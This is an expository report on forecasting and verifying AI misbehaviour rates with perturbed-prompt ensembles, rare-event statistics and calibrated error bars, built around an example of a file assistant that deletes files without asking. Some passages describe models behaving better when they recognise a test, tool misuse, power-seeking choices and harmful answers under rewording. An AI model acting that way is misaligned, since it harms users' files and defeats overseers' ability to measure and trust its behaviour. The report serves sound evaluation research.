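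Work on correctness assumes that a model which knows the answer should give it however the question is worded. SPUQ (Gao and colleagues, 2024) randomly changes the wording and the temperature, and treats variation in the outputs as a warning that the answer may be wrong. *Inv-Entropy* (Song, Ji and colleagues, 2025) builds on this approach. It paraphrases each question nine times, collects several answers to each version, and converts the questions and answers into embeddings. Its uncertainty score measures how varied the questions behind a given answer could have been. The score rises when similar questions get different answers or when different questions get similar answers.

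They measured success with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, their method scored between 0.70 and 0.79 on five benchmarks. Semantic entropy, a well-known method that compares the meanings of repeated answers, scored between 0.52 and 0.68. The margins of error are around 0.05, so the ranking of the better methods is uncertain. On four of the five benchmarks, GPT-3.5-Turbo judged whether its own answers were correct, which is a weak test of correctness.

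*Stable LLM Ensemble* (Niimi, 2025) shows the relationship more directly. Five copies of Llama-3.1-8B rated 1,000 restaurant reviews from one to five stars, and the median rating for each review was the ensemble's answer. The table gives the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy with a maximum of 1.

| Different ratings among the five copies | Reviews | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (all agree) | 225 | 0.94 |
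| 2 | 328 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 427 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 20 | 0.55 |

The last figure rests on only 20 reviews, all from one dataset and tested on one small model. The five copies differed in the worked example in their prompt and in their random seed, but the wording of each review stayed the same. One copy was only 27.5% accurate, so the reviews on which all five agreed may have been especially easy. Even so, the fall from full to partial agreement is large and roughly what one would expect from the theory.

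### Agreement on a wrong answer

Spread can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. On SimpleQA, Qwen-3 0.6B got no questions right, yet its verdicts conflicted between wordings on only about 8% of questions. GPT-4.1 got 38% right and had conflicts on about 30%. Anyone who ranked these models by consistency would prefer the one that knew nothing. (Agreement here means the same verdict of correct, incorrect or not attempted, so some of it reflects declining to answer, and two different wrong answers count as agreeing.)

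The mathematics that Song and colleagues use to justify their method shows why this happens. They consider a model $\hat{f}$ that outputs a number and vary its input slightly, in directions that leave the right answer $f^*$ unchanged. For changes of size $\sigma$, they prove that

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\operatorname{Var}\left[\hat{f}(x')\right] \approx \lVert\nabla\hat{f}\rVert^2 \sin^2\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the direction in which the model's output changes fastest and the direction in which the right answer does. If the model responds to things that shouldn't matter, the angle is large and the outputs vary. But imagine a model whose output is always the right answer plus 5. The two directions coincide, the angle is 0 and so is the variance, and every answer is wrong.

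A company that wants to know whether answers are correct therefore needs some questions with known answers. The file-deletion forecast doesn't need them, because the event is something the assistant does. If the assistant deletes the files under every formulation, the evaluator's forecast is 100%, which gives the company the warning it needs.

### Correcting a forecast from its past errors

Weather services rarely publish raw ensemble output as their final word. They compare old forecasts with what happened and adjust the new ones. Kocsis and Baran describe a standard method for wind speed, which replaces the ensemble with a smooth distribution whose location $\mu$ and variance parameter $\sigma^2$ are

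$$\mu = a + b^2\bar{f} \qquad \sigma^2 = c^2 + d^2S^2$$

Here $\bar{f}$ and $S^2$ are the ensemble's mean and variance. The forecaster chooses the $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ that minimize the average CRPS on recent forecasts. If the best $d$ is close to 0, the spread carries little information and the method assumes about the same error for every forecast.

They tested this correction on two ECMWF ensembles, one physics-based and one AI-based, at 9,246 weather stations between July and November 2025. It improved both and removed much of the physics-based system's lead, so part of the gap between them was error that could be corrected using past data.

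For a yes-or-no behaviour, the evaluator can fit a similar adjustment to the probabilities:

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a + b\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

In the example with overconfident forecasts, the best fit has $a = -0.67$ and $b = 0.69$, which turns a forecast of 90% into 70% and leaves 10% unchanged. The reliability term falls to 0, the Brier score drops from 0.17 to 0.15 and the skill rises from 29% to 37.5%. Resolution stays at 0.09 because relabelling the groups doesn't separate the cases any better. Forecasts of exactly 0 or 100% need a small adjustment first, since the formula is undefined at those values.

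The evaluator should fit the correction on one set of outcomes and score the corrected forecasts on another. Song and colleagues, for example, had to rescale their uncertainty scores against known answers before they could calculate Brier scores, so the Brier scores describe the recalibrated method.

An evaluator also has to decide how much past data to pool. Kocsis and Baran explain that a correction for a single weather station usually works better than a regional one if the station has enough past data. An evaluator faces the same trade-off between a correction for one kind of request and a correction for all of them. Past data also become outdated much faster than in weather forecasting, because a new version of the model may make different mistakes.

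### When the model recognises the test

A model that detects signs of a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Adding more rewordings won't average this out, because every member of the ensemble contains the same clues, such as a folder of obviously invented files. These shared clues may even make the results more similar across the ensemble.

Suppose the assistant deletes files without asking in 1% of the runs it classifies as tests and 4% of the runs it doesn't. If it classifies 60% of the evaluator's runs and 5% of real runs as tests, the evaluator will measure a rate of 2.2%, while the rate for staff will be 3.85%. Based on this data, the evaluator would multiply later forecasts by 1.75. But if the next version classifies 90% of the evaluator's runs as tests, the measured rate falls to 1.3% and the corrected forecast to 2.3%. The real rate would still be 3.85%, and the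 assistant would look safer only because it had become better at recognizing tests.

One remedy is to test with real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI studied this approach in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, published in June 2026. They took conversations between users and an existing model, with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. Signs that the model suspected a test were about as common in these replies as in real use, and far less common than in traditional evaluations. The team's measurements would miss a model that noticed the test and gave no sign of it.

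### OpenAI's predicted and actual rates

Williams and colleagues also checked their predictions after release, which most evaluators never do. They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases of GPT-5-series models between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They finalised the main predictions before looking at the actual rates, although they had updated their method after the model came out.

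Across 60 predictions for three models, the logarithms of the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91. Simply copying the previous model's rates would probably have given a high correlation too, because some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others, and the common ones tend to stay common.

The team compared its forecasts with a baseline that assumes no change. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer than the baseline for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was no better. It was closer in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This is encouraging evidence about the method, but evaluators can't apply it as a rule in advance because nobody knows before a release which rates will change that much.

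The simulation clearly beat one of OpenAI's usual tests, which reuses difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. The test appears in the company's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models. For the larger changes that both methods covered, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, while the difficult prompts did so in 7. To turn the difficult-prompt results into rates, the team fitted a line through earlier models' test results and their actual rates. Even after this recalibration from past errors, the simulation's predictions were closer to the actual rates in 6 of 9 categories.

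Its worst miss concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model superficially uses a search tool as if it were a calculator. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2, 21 times as many. To find the cause, they had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own deployment. Most of the largest errors remained, so these came from differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how the tools behaved. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. For the file assistant, realistic folders and tools may therefore matter more than up-to-date requests.

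Outsiders can't sample ChatGPT's traffic, so Sheahan and Carroll tried WildChat conversations instead. They generated about 100,000 replies from each of five OpenAI models. The predicted rates were wrong by a factor of about 3 on average, and were within a factor of 11 in 95% of cases. That is surprisingly accurate, given that the conversations were two or three years old and about two thirds of them had at most two user messages. But for six kinds of misbehaviour connected with tools and longer tasks, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. Old chat logs will therefore probably be of little help in evaluating an assistant that moves and deletes files.

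Both studies check rates across a whole population of conversations. Because they use one new reply per conversation, they can't show whether a particular request is sensitive to wording, or whether a forecast of 16% for that request is reliable. They also use the same automated graders before and after release, which makes the comparison fair, but any misbehaviour the graders miss would be absent from both the forecast and the outcome.

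### Scoring the people who make the predictions

Alan Chan of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, proposes applying this kind of check to developers in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*. In his "prediction evaluations", a regulator builds on the tests a developer has already run by designing new ones with a wider range of inputs, then describes them to the developer. The developer predicts the results in a monitored setting where it can't run the new tests on the model, and the regulator compares the predictions with what the model does. If the developer predicts poorly, the regulator could require more testing or closer monitoring, or block the release.

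In Chan's example, the developer answers yes or no for each test, and accuracy near 50% suggests poor understanding. That standard works only if the two answers are about equally common. If a behaviour occurs in 4% of cases, a developer who always answers no will be right 96% of the time, even with no understanding of the model. It would be better to ask for probabilities and measure their skill against a baseline. A suitable baseline, which Chan suggests, is predictions from independent people who know only basic facts about the model, such as its size.

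A regulator might want to punish underestimates of danger more heavily, and Chan warns that this would encourage developers to exaggerate. The Brier score shows by how much. If the penalty is $w$ times as large when the behaviour occurs, a developer who believes its probability is $p$ gets the best expected score by stating

$$q = \frac{wp}{wp + 1 - p}$$

With a penalty four times as large, a developer who believes the probability is 20% should report 50%. The regulator would do better to score the predictions evenly and apply its caution when deciding whether to allow the release.

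A more basic objection from Chan is that a developer who is unsure how its test results generalise could just run more tests and skip the predictions. That seems right for situations the developer can test. Predictions matter for situations that nobody can test in advance, and they help only if skill on the new tests carries over to real use, which has not yet been shown. Bröcker and colleagues give another reason for an outside judge. Forecast providers have an incentive to overrate their forecasts, and they can do so even with objective scores by choosing the measures and periods that look best.

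### Predictability as a goal

Some researchers want predictability to become an aim of AI development in its own right. *Predictable artificial intelligence* (Zhou, Casares and colleagues, January 2026) defines predictability as the extent to which people can anticipate key indicators such as performance and safety. The paper imagines six self-driving systems that all succeed on 62.5% of journeys. One fails on winding roads and another in fog, so a passenger can tell when to stay at home. Others fail in no simple pattern, so they are not much use even though they succeed just as often.

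Their measure of unpredictability is the best score that any predictor could achieve within a given budget:

$$U = \min_{\hat{p}\,\in\,\mathcal{F}_b}\ \mathbb{E}\left[S\big(\hat{p}(V \mid i,s,u),\,v\big)\right]$$

A predictor $\hat{p}$ estimates the result $V$ from the task $i$, the system $s$ and the user $u$. $S$ is a score such as the Brier score, $v$ is the actual result, and $\mathcal{F}_b$ contains every predictor that uses no more than $b$ resources. If a system succeeds on a random 70% of tasks, the best possible forecast is 70% every time, and its expected Brier score is 0.21. An ensemble is one candidate predictor, but it takes a lot of compute. If a simple program that reads the request could forecast deletions as well as 50 runs, the company should use the program.

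A system can be predictable and still perform badly. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a system that sorts complaints into five departments and always picks a wrong one, so its accuracy is 0 but its predictability is perfect. (They give a system that picks departments at random a predictability of only 0.20, which looks like an error, since always predicting that it will pick wrongly would be right 80% of the time.) They therefore look for the situations in which a system both performs well enough and is predictable enough, and propose using it only in those.

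The file assistant could work alone on the kinds of request with a low forecast deletion rate, while the software blocks every deletion on the other kinds until the user confirms. The evaluator would then have to check the forecasts for the permitted kinds again with new runs, because some will have qualified through luck in the original test. The true deletion rate for the permitted group is therefore likely to be higher than the original test suggested.

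## Forecasting rare behaviours from a limited number of runs

The file assistant deletes a file without asking in 4% of runs, which is common enough to measure. Suppose it also empties a shared drive on one request in 10,000. At 1,000 requests a day, the staff would lose a drive about every ten days, but an ensemble of 50 runs would have only a 0.5% chance of including a case. Even 10,000 independent runs would have a 37% chance of including none.

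### What a clean test rules out

A test with no events doesn't show that the rate is zero. It rules out only rates high enough that the test would almost certainly have produced an event. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of no events in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

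For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a behaviour never appears in n independent runs, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on its rate at about 3/n. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this rule to safety tests such as AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. If a model gives no harmful answers to them, the upper limit is 0.57%, or about one in 174. A model with a true rate of one in 1,000 would give no harmful answers on the test 59% of the time, and one with a rate of one in 10,000 would do so 95% of the time. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 independent runs with no harmful answers.

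Small tests still have some value, and Kaur doesn't conclude otherwise. Seeing no cases of the behaviour in 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely if the true rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%, so it is good evidence for the lower rate. But it is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, so it is very weak evidence for the lower of those two rates.

### Why correlated wordings weaken the limit

As with the overall deletion rate, runs that share a request count for less than independent ones. For groups of $m$ runs with a correlation of $\rho$ within each group, the effective number of runs is

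$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

If 1,000 runs come in groups of 10, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, they are equivalent to about 182 independent runs (1,000/5.5). If none of the runs shows the behaviour, the 95% upper limit on its rate rises from 0.3% to about 1.6%.

Kaur warns that this is only an approximation, because the formula describes the variance of an average, not the chance of seeing no events. Kaur prefers a beta-binomial model, in which each group has its own rate, drawn from a Beta distribution. That model gives a limit of about 1.0% in this example.

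| Assumption about the 1,000 runs | Upper limit | Events per million requests |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| Correlation 0.5, beta-binomial model | 1.0% | 10,000 |
| Correlation 0.5, effective number of 182 | 1.6% | 16,000 |
| Each group of 10 always agrees | 3% | 30,000 |

A behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 requests would occur 100 times per million. Even the lowest of these limits is 30 times that rate, so none of them can rule the behaviour out.

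The evaluator also can't estimate the correlation from a test with no events, because every group of runs has the same result. They could use the correlation from a more common behaviour, such as ordinary deletions, or assume the worst. For the full file-deletion test, the worst case is that all 50 runs of a request always agree. The 10,000 runs then count as 200, and the limit is 1.5% instead of 0.03%.

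### How much refusals change with wording and repetition

A behaviour can depend strongly on wording, as refusals of harmless requests show. *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (2026) tested several wordings of requests for recommendations of local businesses and professionals. One wording, which asked for a list, was never refused. Two others, about advice and trust, were refused 64 to 84% of the time for doctors and nursing homes. An evaluator who tested only the list wording could have run it thousands of times and reported a very low upper limit on the refusal rate.

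In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave five models 370 harmful requests in five forms each, including a paraphrase and a translation. The average rate of unsafe answers stayed between about 8 and 13% across the forms. But for 5 to 13% of the requests, depending on the model, the original got a safe answer and at least one other form got an unsafe one. The team also reworded 250 harmless prompts, and the models newly refused 6 to 18% of them in at least one form.

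Some increase was inevitable, because more attempts give more chances to fail. Across the five forms, 12 to 28% of the requests had at least one unsafe answer. If the results for each form had been independent, the figure would have been 26 to 58%, so the results were clearly correlated.

Zhou and colleagues also ran the original requests five times on two of the models at temperature 0, to separate the effect of wording from chance. No safe request became unsafe, though by the rule of three, 0 out of 370 is still compatible with a rate of 0.8%. By contrast, the latest version of *The Instability of Safety* (October 2026) reports that 5 to 12% of requests changed label between repeats at temperature 0, and 13 to 24% at temperature 1. That study used smaller models and had a third label for partial compliance, which gives borderline answers more ways to change. Some of its label changes at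 temperature 0 were errors by the judge model.

Very large samples reveal much rarer failures. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, drew 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests from five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests with greedy decoding, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 samples at temperature 1. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

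If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 50,000, those errors alone would produce Olmo's 17.9%, but not Llama's 74%. Anyone who measures a rare behaviour should therefore read the flagged cases.

### Extrapolating from the worst queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to forecast behaviours too rare to appear in the test. A query that produced no harmful answer may still have had a small chance of producing one. They call this chance the query's elicitation probability. An evaluator can estimate it by sampling many answers and counting the harmful ones. If the behaviour is writing a specific sentence, the evaluator can instead multiply the model's probabilities for each token of that sentence, which takes a single pass through the model.

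Much of the risk often comes from the few worst queries, so the method estimates how bad the worst query becomes as the number of queries grows. It converts each probability $p_i$ into a score,

$$\psi_i = -\ln(-\ln p_i)$$

which rises as $p_i$ rises. Let $\psi(n)$ be the score that one query in $n$ exceeds. For large $n$, the method assumes a straight line:

$$\psi(n) \approx a + b\ln n$$

The evaluator fits $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test, extends the line to the number of queries expected in use, and converts the result back into a probability.

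For example, suppose that one query in 100 has a probability above 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 0.1%. Between these two thresholds, $-\ln p$ falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. The line predicts the same proportional fall for every further tenfold increase in the number of queries, so one query in 10,000 should exceed 0.56% and one in 100,000 should exceed 2.1%.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many random values follows one of three types of distribution, and the line fits the Gumbel type. Jones and colleagues have no proof that language models belong to this type, but argue for it by analogy with how a model's training error falls as computing power grows.

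### How the extrapolations compared with larger samples

In the main test, a language model wrote 100,000 queries on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to make forecasts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, then compared the forecasts with results on much larger sets. Their method fitted a line to the ten highest scores, while the baseline fitted a normal distribution to all the scores.

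| Forecast | Typical error, tail method | Typical error, baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries | Factor of 50 | Factor of 250 |
| Share of queries above a chosen probability | Factor of 6 | Factor of 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output overall | Factor of 20 | Factor of 300 |

The tail method is much better than the baseline, but its average error, a factor of 50, is still large. For the highest probability, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of 10. If the average covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is. The method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

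Most of these tests used the probability of one exact sentence, although a model can give the same information in many ways. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled whole answers and looked for a key term. Its forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5, compared with 3 for assuming that the worst query in the test was the worst there would be. But the forecasts extended only to 10,000 queries and covered probabilities large enough to measure with a few hundred samples.

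The method also worked on harmless inputs. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 ordinary system prompts, such as instructions for a sales or medical assistant, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions that offered a power-seeking or similar option. The method's forecast of the highest probability of that option was wrong by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the baseline. Its advantage was smaller when no system prompt in the test had made the bad option the likelier one, which is when a developer would most need a forecast. In those cases, the error was 14 points for the method and 18 for the baseline.

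All these forecasts assume that queries in real use come from the same distribution as those in the test. The ten highest scores also depend on which queries were in the test, and the method gives no margin of error. Even the largest checks of the forecasts were small compared with real use, because checking a forecast for a billion queries would take a billion queries.

The method would not work unchanged for the file-deletion test. If the true rate is one in 10,000, five runs of a formulation will almost always give a measured rate of 0, for which the score is undefined. The ten highest scores might also come from ten formulations of a single request, which would be little help in forecasting how the model behaves on other requests.

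### Later methods and newer models

Sampling enough answers to measure a tiny probability takes a lot of compute. Angell and colleagues reduce it with importance sampling, a standard technique for rare events. They draw $k$ answers from an altered model $q$ that misbehaves more often, and weight each one by how likely the original model $p$ was to write it:

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

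Here $h(x_i)$ is 1 if answer $x_i$ is harmful and 0 otherwise. Estimates from 1,000 answers mostly agreed with counts from 10,000 ordinary answers. The method needs access to the model's weights. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids the altered model by repeatedly shifting sampling to partly written answers that look more likely to end in the rare event.

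With these more efficient estimates, Angell and colleagues measured the probability of a harmful answer for 25 ordinary rewrites of each of 309 harmful requests. The probability often changed by several orders of magnitude from one rewrite to another. They then used 30% of the rewrites to accurately forecast the worst probabilities among the other 70%. This was an easier test than extrapolating to a thousand times as many queries, because the random split put versions of nearly every request in both groups, and the second group was little more than twice as large as the first.

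The models in that study had at most about 14 billion weights. Evidence on the frontier models of 2026 is scarcer and concerns an added instruction, which isn't a perturbation in the sense used here. *History Anchors* (2026) tested models on 100 scenarios with and without one extra sentence in the system prompt. The sentence raised the rate of unsafe choices by 96 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and 91 for Claude Opus 4.7, but by only 3 for GPT-5.4 nano. GPT-5.5's rate was at most 4% without the sentence, and no extrapolation from those runs would have predicted the rate with it, so a forecast can fail when a model is used under different conditions from the test.

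### The forecaster's dilemma

Judging forecasters only on the disasters that happened favours those who always predict disaster. Suppose one forecaster correctly gives every request a 0.1% chance of a wiped drive, and another gives every request a 100% chance. On the requests where a drive was wiped, the second forecaster has a perfect Brier score of 0 and the first scores 0.998, almost the worst possible. Over all requests, the second scores 0.999 and the first scores 0.001.

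Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, show that judging forecasts only on extreme outcomes can favour the worse forecaster. In a simulation, one forecaster made the best possible predictions and another added 2.5 to each of them. The second forecaster's mean squared error was about ten times higher overall (6.96 against 0.67), but lower on the highest 5% of outcomes (1.61 against 2.12). A forecaster who expects to be judged only after disasters therefore has a reason to exaggerate.

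The problem affects current comparisons of weather models. In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared three AI models with ECMWF's physics-based model on record heat, cold and wind in 2022. The physics-based model generally did best when the score covered only the places and times where a record occurred. But it predicted 52% more heat records than occurred, and 65% of its predicted heat records were false alarms. Aurora, one of the AI models, missed more of the heat records, but only 29% of its predictions were false alarms. Aurora generally did best when the score also counted false alarms.

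An evaluator makes the same mistake by collecting incidents and checking whether the ensemble gave each one a high probability, because a correct forecast for a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 requests will nearly always have been low.

### Verifying forecasts of rare behaviours

The remedy is to score every forecast, including those for requests where nothing happened, and to group them by stated probability, as in a reliability diagram, instead of by outcome. If the evaluator gave each of a million requests a one-in-10,000 chance, about 100 events should occur if the forecasts are right. If the requests are also independent, the count would usually fall between 80 and 120, so 200 events would show that the forecasts were too low. With only 10,000 requests, the expected count is 1, and even if the true rate were three times the forecast, there would be no events 5% of the time.

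The Brier score barely distinguishes between very small probabilities. Suppose the true rate is one in 10,000, and one forecaster predicts that rate while another predicts one in a million. Over a million requests, their total Brier scores would be about 99.99 and 100.00 (lower is better). The logarithmic score is $-\ln$ of the probability given to what happened. It separates the two forecasters much better, with totals of about 1,021 and 1,383, but it gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of exactly 0 if the event occurs. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a score that stays finite in such cases.

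For harms that vary in size, Lerch and colleagues recommend weighted scores that emphasise extreme values but keep every case. To judge forecasts of very large deletions, for example, the evaluator could calculate the CRPS only for thresholds above 100 files. A forecast that gave a high chance of losing 500 files would still be penalised when no files were lost.

Weighted scores can penalise one kind of mistake more than another. Biegert and colleagues used one that penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a comparable miss, which would be a poor choice if failing to predict a wiped drive does far more harm than giving an unnecessary warning.

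An extrapolation also needs a check before release, when there are no real outcomes to compare it with. The evaluator could forecast from 1,000 queries to 10,000, run the 10,000, and extend the forecast further only if it was accurate. Wordings of the same request should not be split between the queries used to make the forecast and those used to check it, or the check will mostly test whether the method can predict new wordings of requests it has already seen.

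## Reporting behavioural uncertainty in an evaluation

An evaluator could summarize the file-deletion test in one sentence: "The assistant deleted files without asking in 4% of runs." The company would then know the average, but not which requests are risky or how far off the 4% might be. The fuller report below takes about half a page. Its new details, such as the two groups of requests, are invented, like the rest of the example.

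| Item | Report |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | The assistant removes a user's file before the user agrees to it, according to the computer's log |
| Population | Requests in English from this company's office staff to tidy, move or remove files during the first month |
| System | Version 1.3, with the product's own system prompt, tools and temperature (0.7) |
| Input changes | The user's wording only: the original and nine rewordings by a language model. People checked 300 rewordings |
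| Size | 200 requests × 10 wordings × 5 runs = 10,000 runs |
| Rate | 4%, or about 40 deletions per 1,000 requests |
| 95% interval | 3.0 to 5.0%, for new requests and new wordings of the same kind |
| Spread across wordings | 150 requests: no deletions. 50 requests: two wordings at 80%, eight at 0 (standard deviation 34 points) |
| Worst group | Requests that don't name the files (50 of 200): 16%. All others: no deletions in 7,500 runs, upper limit 2% |
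| Horizon | The request helps to predict the type of action for about 20 steps |
| Calibration | Not yet checked against real use |

The cautious upper limit is 2%, which assumes that all 50 runs of a request always agree. The evaluator keeps the calibration row despite having no result to report, because readers might otherwise assume that someone had checked calibration.

Suppose the company can restore deleted files from a backup and has decided to tolerate a rate of up to 5%. If it read only the one-sentence version, it would release the assistant without restrictions, which would lead to about 40 deletions a day at 1,000 requests a day. If it read the half-page version, it would see that every deletion in the test came from the quarter of requests that don't name the files, and it could make the software ask for confirmation before deleting anything on those requests. The other 750 requests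 a day wouldn't have this protection, but they would lead to only 15 deletions even at the upper limit.

The fuller report can also keep a company from rejecting a useful product. A company with a limit of 3% would reject the assistant if it saw only the average, even though it could let the assistant work unsupervised on requests that name the files.

All this depends on the evaluator having defined the two groups before the test, instead of searching the results afterwards for a risky quarter.

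### Why one error bar isn't enough

The report gives an interval of 3.0 to 5.0%, but the same 10,000 runs support several other intervals around the same 4%. The right one depends on what the reader wants to predict.

| What the reader wants to predict | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| The rate on the same requests in the same wordings | 3.8 to 4.2% |
| The rate on the same requests in new wordings | 3.3 to 4.7% |
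| The rate on new requests in new wordings | 3.0 to 5.0% |
| The share of tomorrow's 1,000 requests that end in a deletion | 2.5 to 5.5% |

The first three come from the variance formula for the nested design, without the terms for whatever stays fixed. The last is wider because a single day's count also varies by chance, so the company shouldn't conclude from 53 deletions in one day that something has changed.

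Extra repeats would noticeably narrow only the first interval. More data would not shrink the 34-point standard deviation between wordings, because it describes how the assistant behaves rather than how precise the test is.

None of these intervals allows for a mistake that affects the whole test. If real staff write in ways the rewording model never imitates, or if the assistant recognises the test and behaves better, the true rate could be 8% and every interval in the table would miss it. *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?* (2025) similarly criticises work on error bars for language models for dealing mainly with the uncertainty from having a limited number of questions. Readers can use only the calibration row for reassurance about other sources of uncertainty.

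An error bar therefore needs a label. Under a checklist reproduced in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026), authors should state which sources of variation their error bars capture, how they calculated the bars, and whether the bars show a standard deviation or a standard error. For the file assistant, the standard deviation is 34 points and the standard error is half a point. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* argues that even a correctly labelled standard error can mislead, because people read too much into short bars. A bar of one standard error either side of 4% runs from 3.5 to 4.5%, and such bars miss the true rate about a third of the time.

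### What Miller and NIST recommend

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treated an evaluation as an experiment on a sample of questions and made five recommendations:

1. Calculate a standard error for every score.
2. Cluster questions that belong together.
3. Reduce noise by having the model answer each question several times, or by using its token probabilities where possible.
4. Compare two models question by question.
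5. Work out in advance whether the test has enough questions to detect the difference of interest.

Miller also proposed printing the number of questions, the number of clusters and the standard error next to each score. Accounting for clusters can make the standard error much larger. MGSM, a mathematics test, contains 250 problems, each in ten languages. The clustered standard error for an Anthropic model was 1.62 points, compared with 0.86 when Miller treated all 2,500 questions as independent. On DROP, a reading test, the clustered standard error was three times the unclustered one. Ten wordings of one request are much like ten translations of one problem, so the file-deletion test clusters by request.

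Miller also warns against lowering the temperature just to get steadier results. For example, a model's chance of being right on a set of true-or-false questions might be spread evenly between 0 and 100%. At temperature 0 it always gives its likelier answer, so it gets each question either always right or always wrong. This triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. Asking each question once at temperature 1 also gives a total variance of 1/4, but repeats can reduce that variance only at temperature 1.

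Miller's formulas include two sources of variation, the choice of questions and the randomness of the answers. They have no separate term for wording.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued two documents on the subject in early 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on one of them, a draft called AI 800-2, until the end of March. According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, the draft recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors and limiting claims to what the benchmark covers. It also acknowledges that an analysis "may not statistically account for factors such as prompt format".

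That last passage appears in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). The Princeton team had tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, and found that agents often coped well with real technical faults, such as a tool timing out, but failed when someone reworded the instructions. The comment asks NIST to go further and recommend reporting how results vary between repeated runs and under rewording, along with the worst outcomes and how severe the failures were. The half-page report above counts a deleted shopping list and a deleted contract as one deletion each, so a company with irreplaceable files should add a row for severity.

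The other document, NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3), distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which concerns the exact questions in a test, from "generalized accuracy", which concerns the wider population of similar questions. These correspond to the first and third rows of the table of intervals. The choice between them can change a conclusion. In NIST's results for 22 models, some pairs may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

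NIST also demonstrates generalized linear mixed models, which estimate how much results vary between questions and how inconsistent a model is on the same question. Its example is two tasks on which a set of models averaged roughly 83%. On one, word problems about simple tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than others. On the other, which asked whether logical arguments were valid, the questions were more alike and the answers to each one less consistent. An evaluator could extend such a model to wording:

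$$\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \mu + u_i + v_{ij}$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the chance of a deletion on wording $j$ of request $i$, $\mu$ sets the general level, $u_i$ is the effect of the request and $v_{ij}$ is the effect of the wording. NIST notes that these models need more assumptions than simple averages but usually give narrower intervals. Analysts usually assume that $u$ and $v$ follow bell curves. That would fit the file-deletion data badly, because most wordings have a rate of 0 and a few have a rate of 80%, so clustering by request is safer for the overall rate.

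### Guidance on what else to disclose

In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) review 373 studies of evaluation and safety, and focus more on disclosure than on formulas. They want every study to include its exact prompt template, decoding settings, rule for ordering items, number of prompt variants and method of combining the results. If reasonable changes to the prompt reverse the ranking of two models, they want the evaluator to report the reversal instead of picking one order. For safety tests, they also ask for the definition of the behaviour, the number of attempts allowed, the rule for scoring partial refusals and the effect of any safeguards on harmless requests.

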